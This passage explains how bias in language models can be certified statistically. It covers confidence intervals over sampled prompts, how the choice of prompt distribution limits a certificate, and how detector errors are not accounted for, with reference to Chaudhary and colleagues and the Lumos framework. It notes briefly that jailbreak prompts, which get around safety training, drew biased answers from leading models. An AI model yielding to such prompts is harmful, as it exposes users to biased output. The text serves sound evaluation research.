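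For a classifier, the detector could check whether all the labels match. The certificate would then be a confidence interval for the share of prompt sets without a flip. Adding more groups would tend to lower that share, just as longer word lists raise the any-swap flip rate.

The result holds for the distribution of prompts the tester chose. Chaudhary and colleagues used random strings, mixtures of known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and slightly altered jailbreaks. The two kinds of jailbreak prompt easily drew biased answers from leading models of the time. A certificate based on random strings would not reveal that weakness, and one based on jailbreaks would give little information about ordinary use. Both certificates describe average behaviour, so some prompts can produce biased answers every time even when the certified figure is high.

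The interval is also limited because it accounts for chance in the draws but not for the detector's mistakes. If the detector misses a kind of bias, more draws will only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. *Lumos* (2025), a later framework for certifying language models, includes a similar test for counterfactual bias and also relies on a separate judge of the answers. When the task is to choose a label, comparing the labels directly avoids this problem.
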